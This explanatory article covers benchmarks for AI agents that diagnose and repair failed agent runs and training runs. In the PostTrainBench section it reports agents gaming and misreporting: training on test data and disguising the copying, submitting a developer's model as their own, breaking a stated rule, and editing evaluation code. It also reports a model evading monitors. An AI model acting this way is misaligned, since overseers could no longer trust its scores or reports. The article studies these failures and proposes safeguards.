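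A stronger test changes the suspected step and checks whether the outcome changes. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) did this with agents in a simulated retail back office. A diagnosing model chose one step in a failed run and one replacement action. The software then restored the exact state before that step and let the original agent continue from the replacement action, five times. As a control, it did the same five times with the agent's original action. A diagnosis earned 60 points if four of the five changed runs and one of the five controls succeeded.

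The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures. Five of the failures went unrepaired by all 13 models. These results measure naming the cause and choosing a repair together, but not detecting the failure, because the models were told that the run had failed.

In a second test, supervising models watched runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail, and could replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the weakest of five supervisors at preventing them. Its score on the same runs was 14.5 points lower when it had to intervene live. A tool that writes convincing explanations of finished runs may therefore be a poor choice for monitoring runs in progress.

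### Why a learning curve is harder to explain

A failed transcript often has a decisive step, such as issuing a refund for the wrong amount, but a stalled training run usually doesn't. Each point on its reward curve averages many rollouts, and each update adds their effects to those of every earlier update. With 256 rollouts per step, a run has 76,800 rollouts after 300 steps. If the grader is wrong or the learning rate is too high, the fault affects the whole run, so looking for the first bad step may not help. Methods for locating a bad step are more relevant when a corrupt batch causes a sudden spike.

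Explanations are also easier to test for a transcript than for a training run. Canale and Soulis could restore the environment exactly and continue from any point, which required only some model calls. Continuing a training run from a checkpoint may take many GPU-hours, and each proposed change has to be tested with several seeds.

The benchmark also includes only failures that were stable enough to test. Of 124 clean failures on first attempts, 78 happened consistently when the agent tried again, and the final 62 rarely succeeded when the software replayed the agent's original action. This makes sense for a benchmark, but a team with a stalled run can't select its failures this way. Its failure may depend on the seed, and unlike the outcome of a refund task, the model's real ability can't be checked exactly.

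### When the diagnosing agent also runs the training

An agent that can change the data, code and training settings may cause the problem it later has to diagnose. In March 2026, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues) tested this kind of agent. Each agent had internet access and ten hours on one GPU to raise a small base model's score on a target benchmark. The rules banned training on test data or submitting a different model.

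Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and their developers' own fine-tuned versions scored 51.1%. The same base models reached 18.1% when the prompt included worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format.

A language-model judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, mostly on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. In one case, it put test problems into the training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit.

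Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to break the rules. Their results give this limited support, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second with 21.6%, had no violations. The judge can miss violations or report false ones, so the counts are approximate.

Agents also broke rules unrelated to test data. After failing repeatedly to fine-tune a model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's interface, then did so hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its working context. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent changed the evaluation code to raise its score.

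One form of contamination looks very much like good diagnosis. Opus 4.6 studied which items the model had failed on a function-calling test, then generated training data aimed at those failures. This is normal practice when the failures come from a separate development set. Here they came from the test itself, so a higher score no longer showed whether the model had learned the general skill.

An agent with this much access can make a stalled run look fixed on the graph without helping the model learn. The simplest protection is to keep the final test items and the grader where the agent can't read or change them, and to have someone else run the final evaluation. Checking that the submitted weights were trained from the assigned model would catch an agent that swapped in a different one.

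Reading the agent's reasoning is a useful extra check, but it isn't sufficient. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. Those tests deliberately pushed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. The tests don't measure how often Astra would hide a mistake in ordinary work, but they do show that an agent can misbehave without its reasoning revealing it.

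### The case for trusting newer agents

The pessimistic results above may already be outdated. Scores on PostTrainBench rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Opus 4.5, released that November, and 23.2% for Opus 4.6 a few months later. The failed repairs in RFT-FaultBench came from Qwen-Plus, and a stronger model might choose better ones. GPT-6 Astra's result on OpenAI's research bugs suggests that diagnosis has also improved.

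Agents have also gotten entire training systems to work. In one PostTrainBench run, Opus 4.5's first training attempt timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the dataset from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, fixed a missing configuration file that prevented evaluation, and trained again. The model's HumanEval score rose from 0% on a 20-problem check to 37.3% on 150 problems. The agent had also written a filter to keep test problems out of the training data.

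Chen, Yang and colleagues report a larger success with RL in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, an agent raised a model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by starting with SFT and then using GRPO with fresh rollouts. This required a working connection between the policy, the environment and the trainer, where many silent faults arise.

This ability was also uneven on the same benchmark. On DeepSearchQA, a search task, the gain was only 2.75 points, which was within the noise. Changing the language model behind one agent moved its improvement on interactive tasks from near zero to 78 points. Within the fixed budgets, supervised methods usually produced the best final model, and RL did so only on ALFWorld.

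These successes are strong evidence that agents can build and repair training systems when they get clear feedback, but weaker evidence that they can explain a stall. A timeout or a missing file produces an error message, and an agent can reach a high score by trying many recipes and keeping the best, without knowing why the others failed. A controlled comparison like FARL's would test an agent's explanation in a way that a final score doesn't.

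A model's general strength may also be a poor guide to how well it diagnoses faults. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth of 13 and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked twelfth. These rankings don't show that smaller models are better, because no difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their highest effort setting. But even the newest flagship needs to be tested on diagnosis.

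A team can run such a test on its own software by planting known faults in short runs. The set should include pairs of faults, runs that change a lot for good reasons, and plenty of healthy runs. Thirty healthy runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The team should also rerun some faulty configurations without any repair to see whether the tool's repairs do better than chance.
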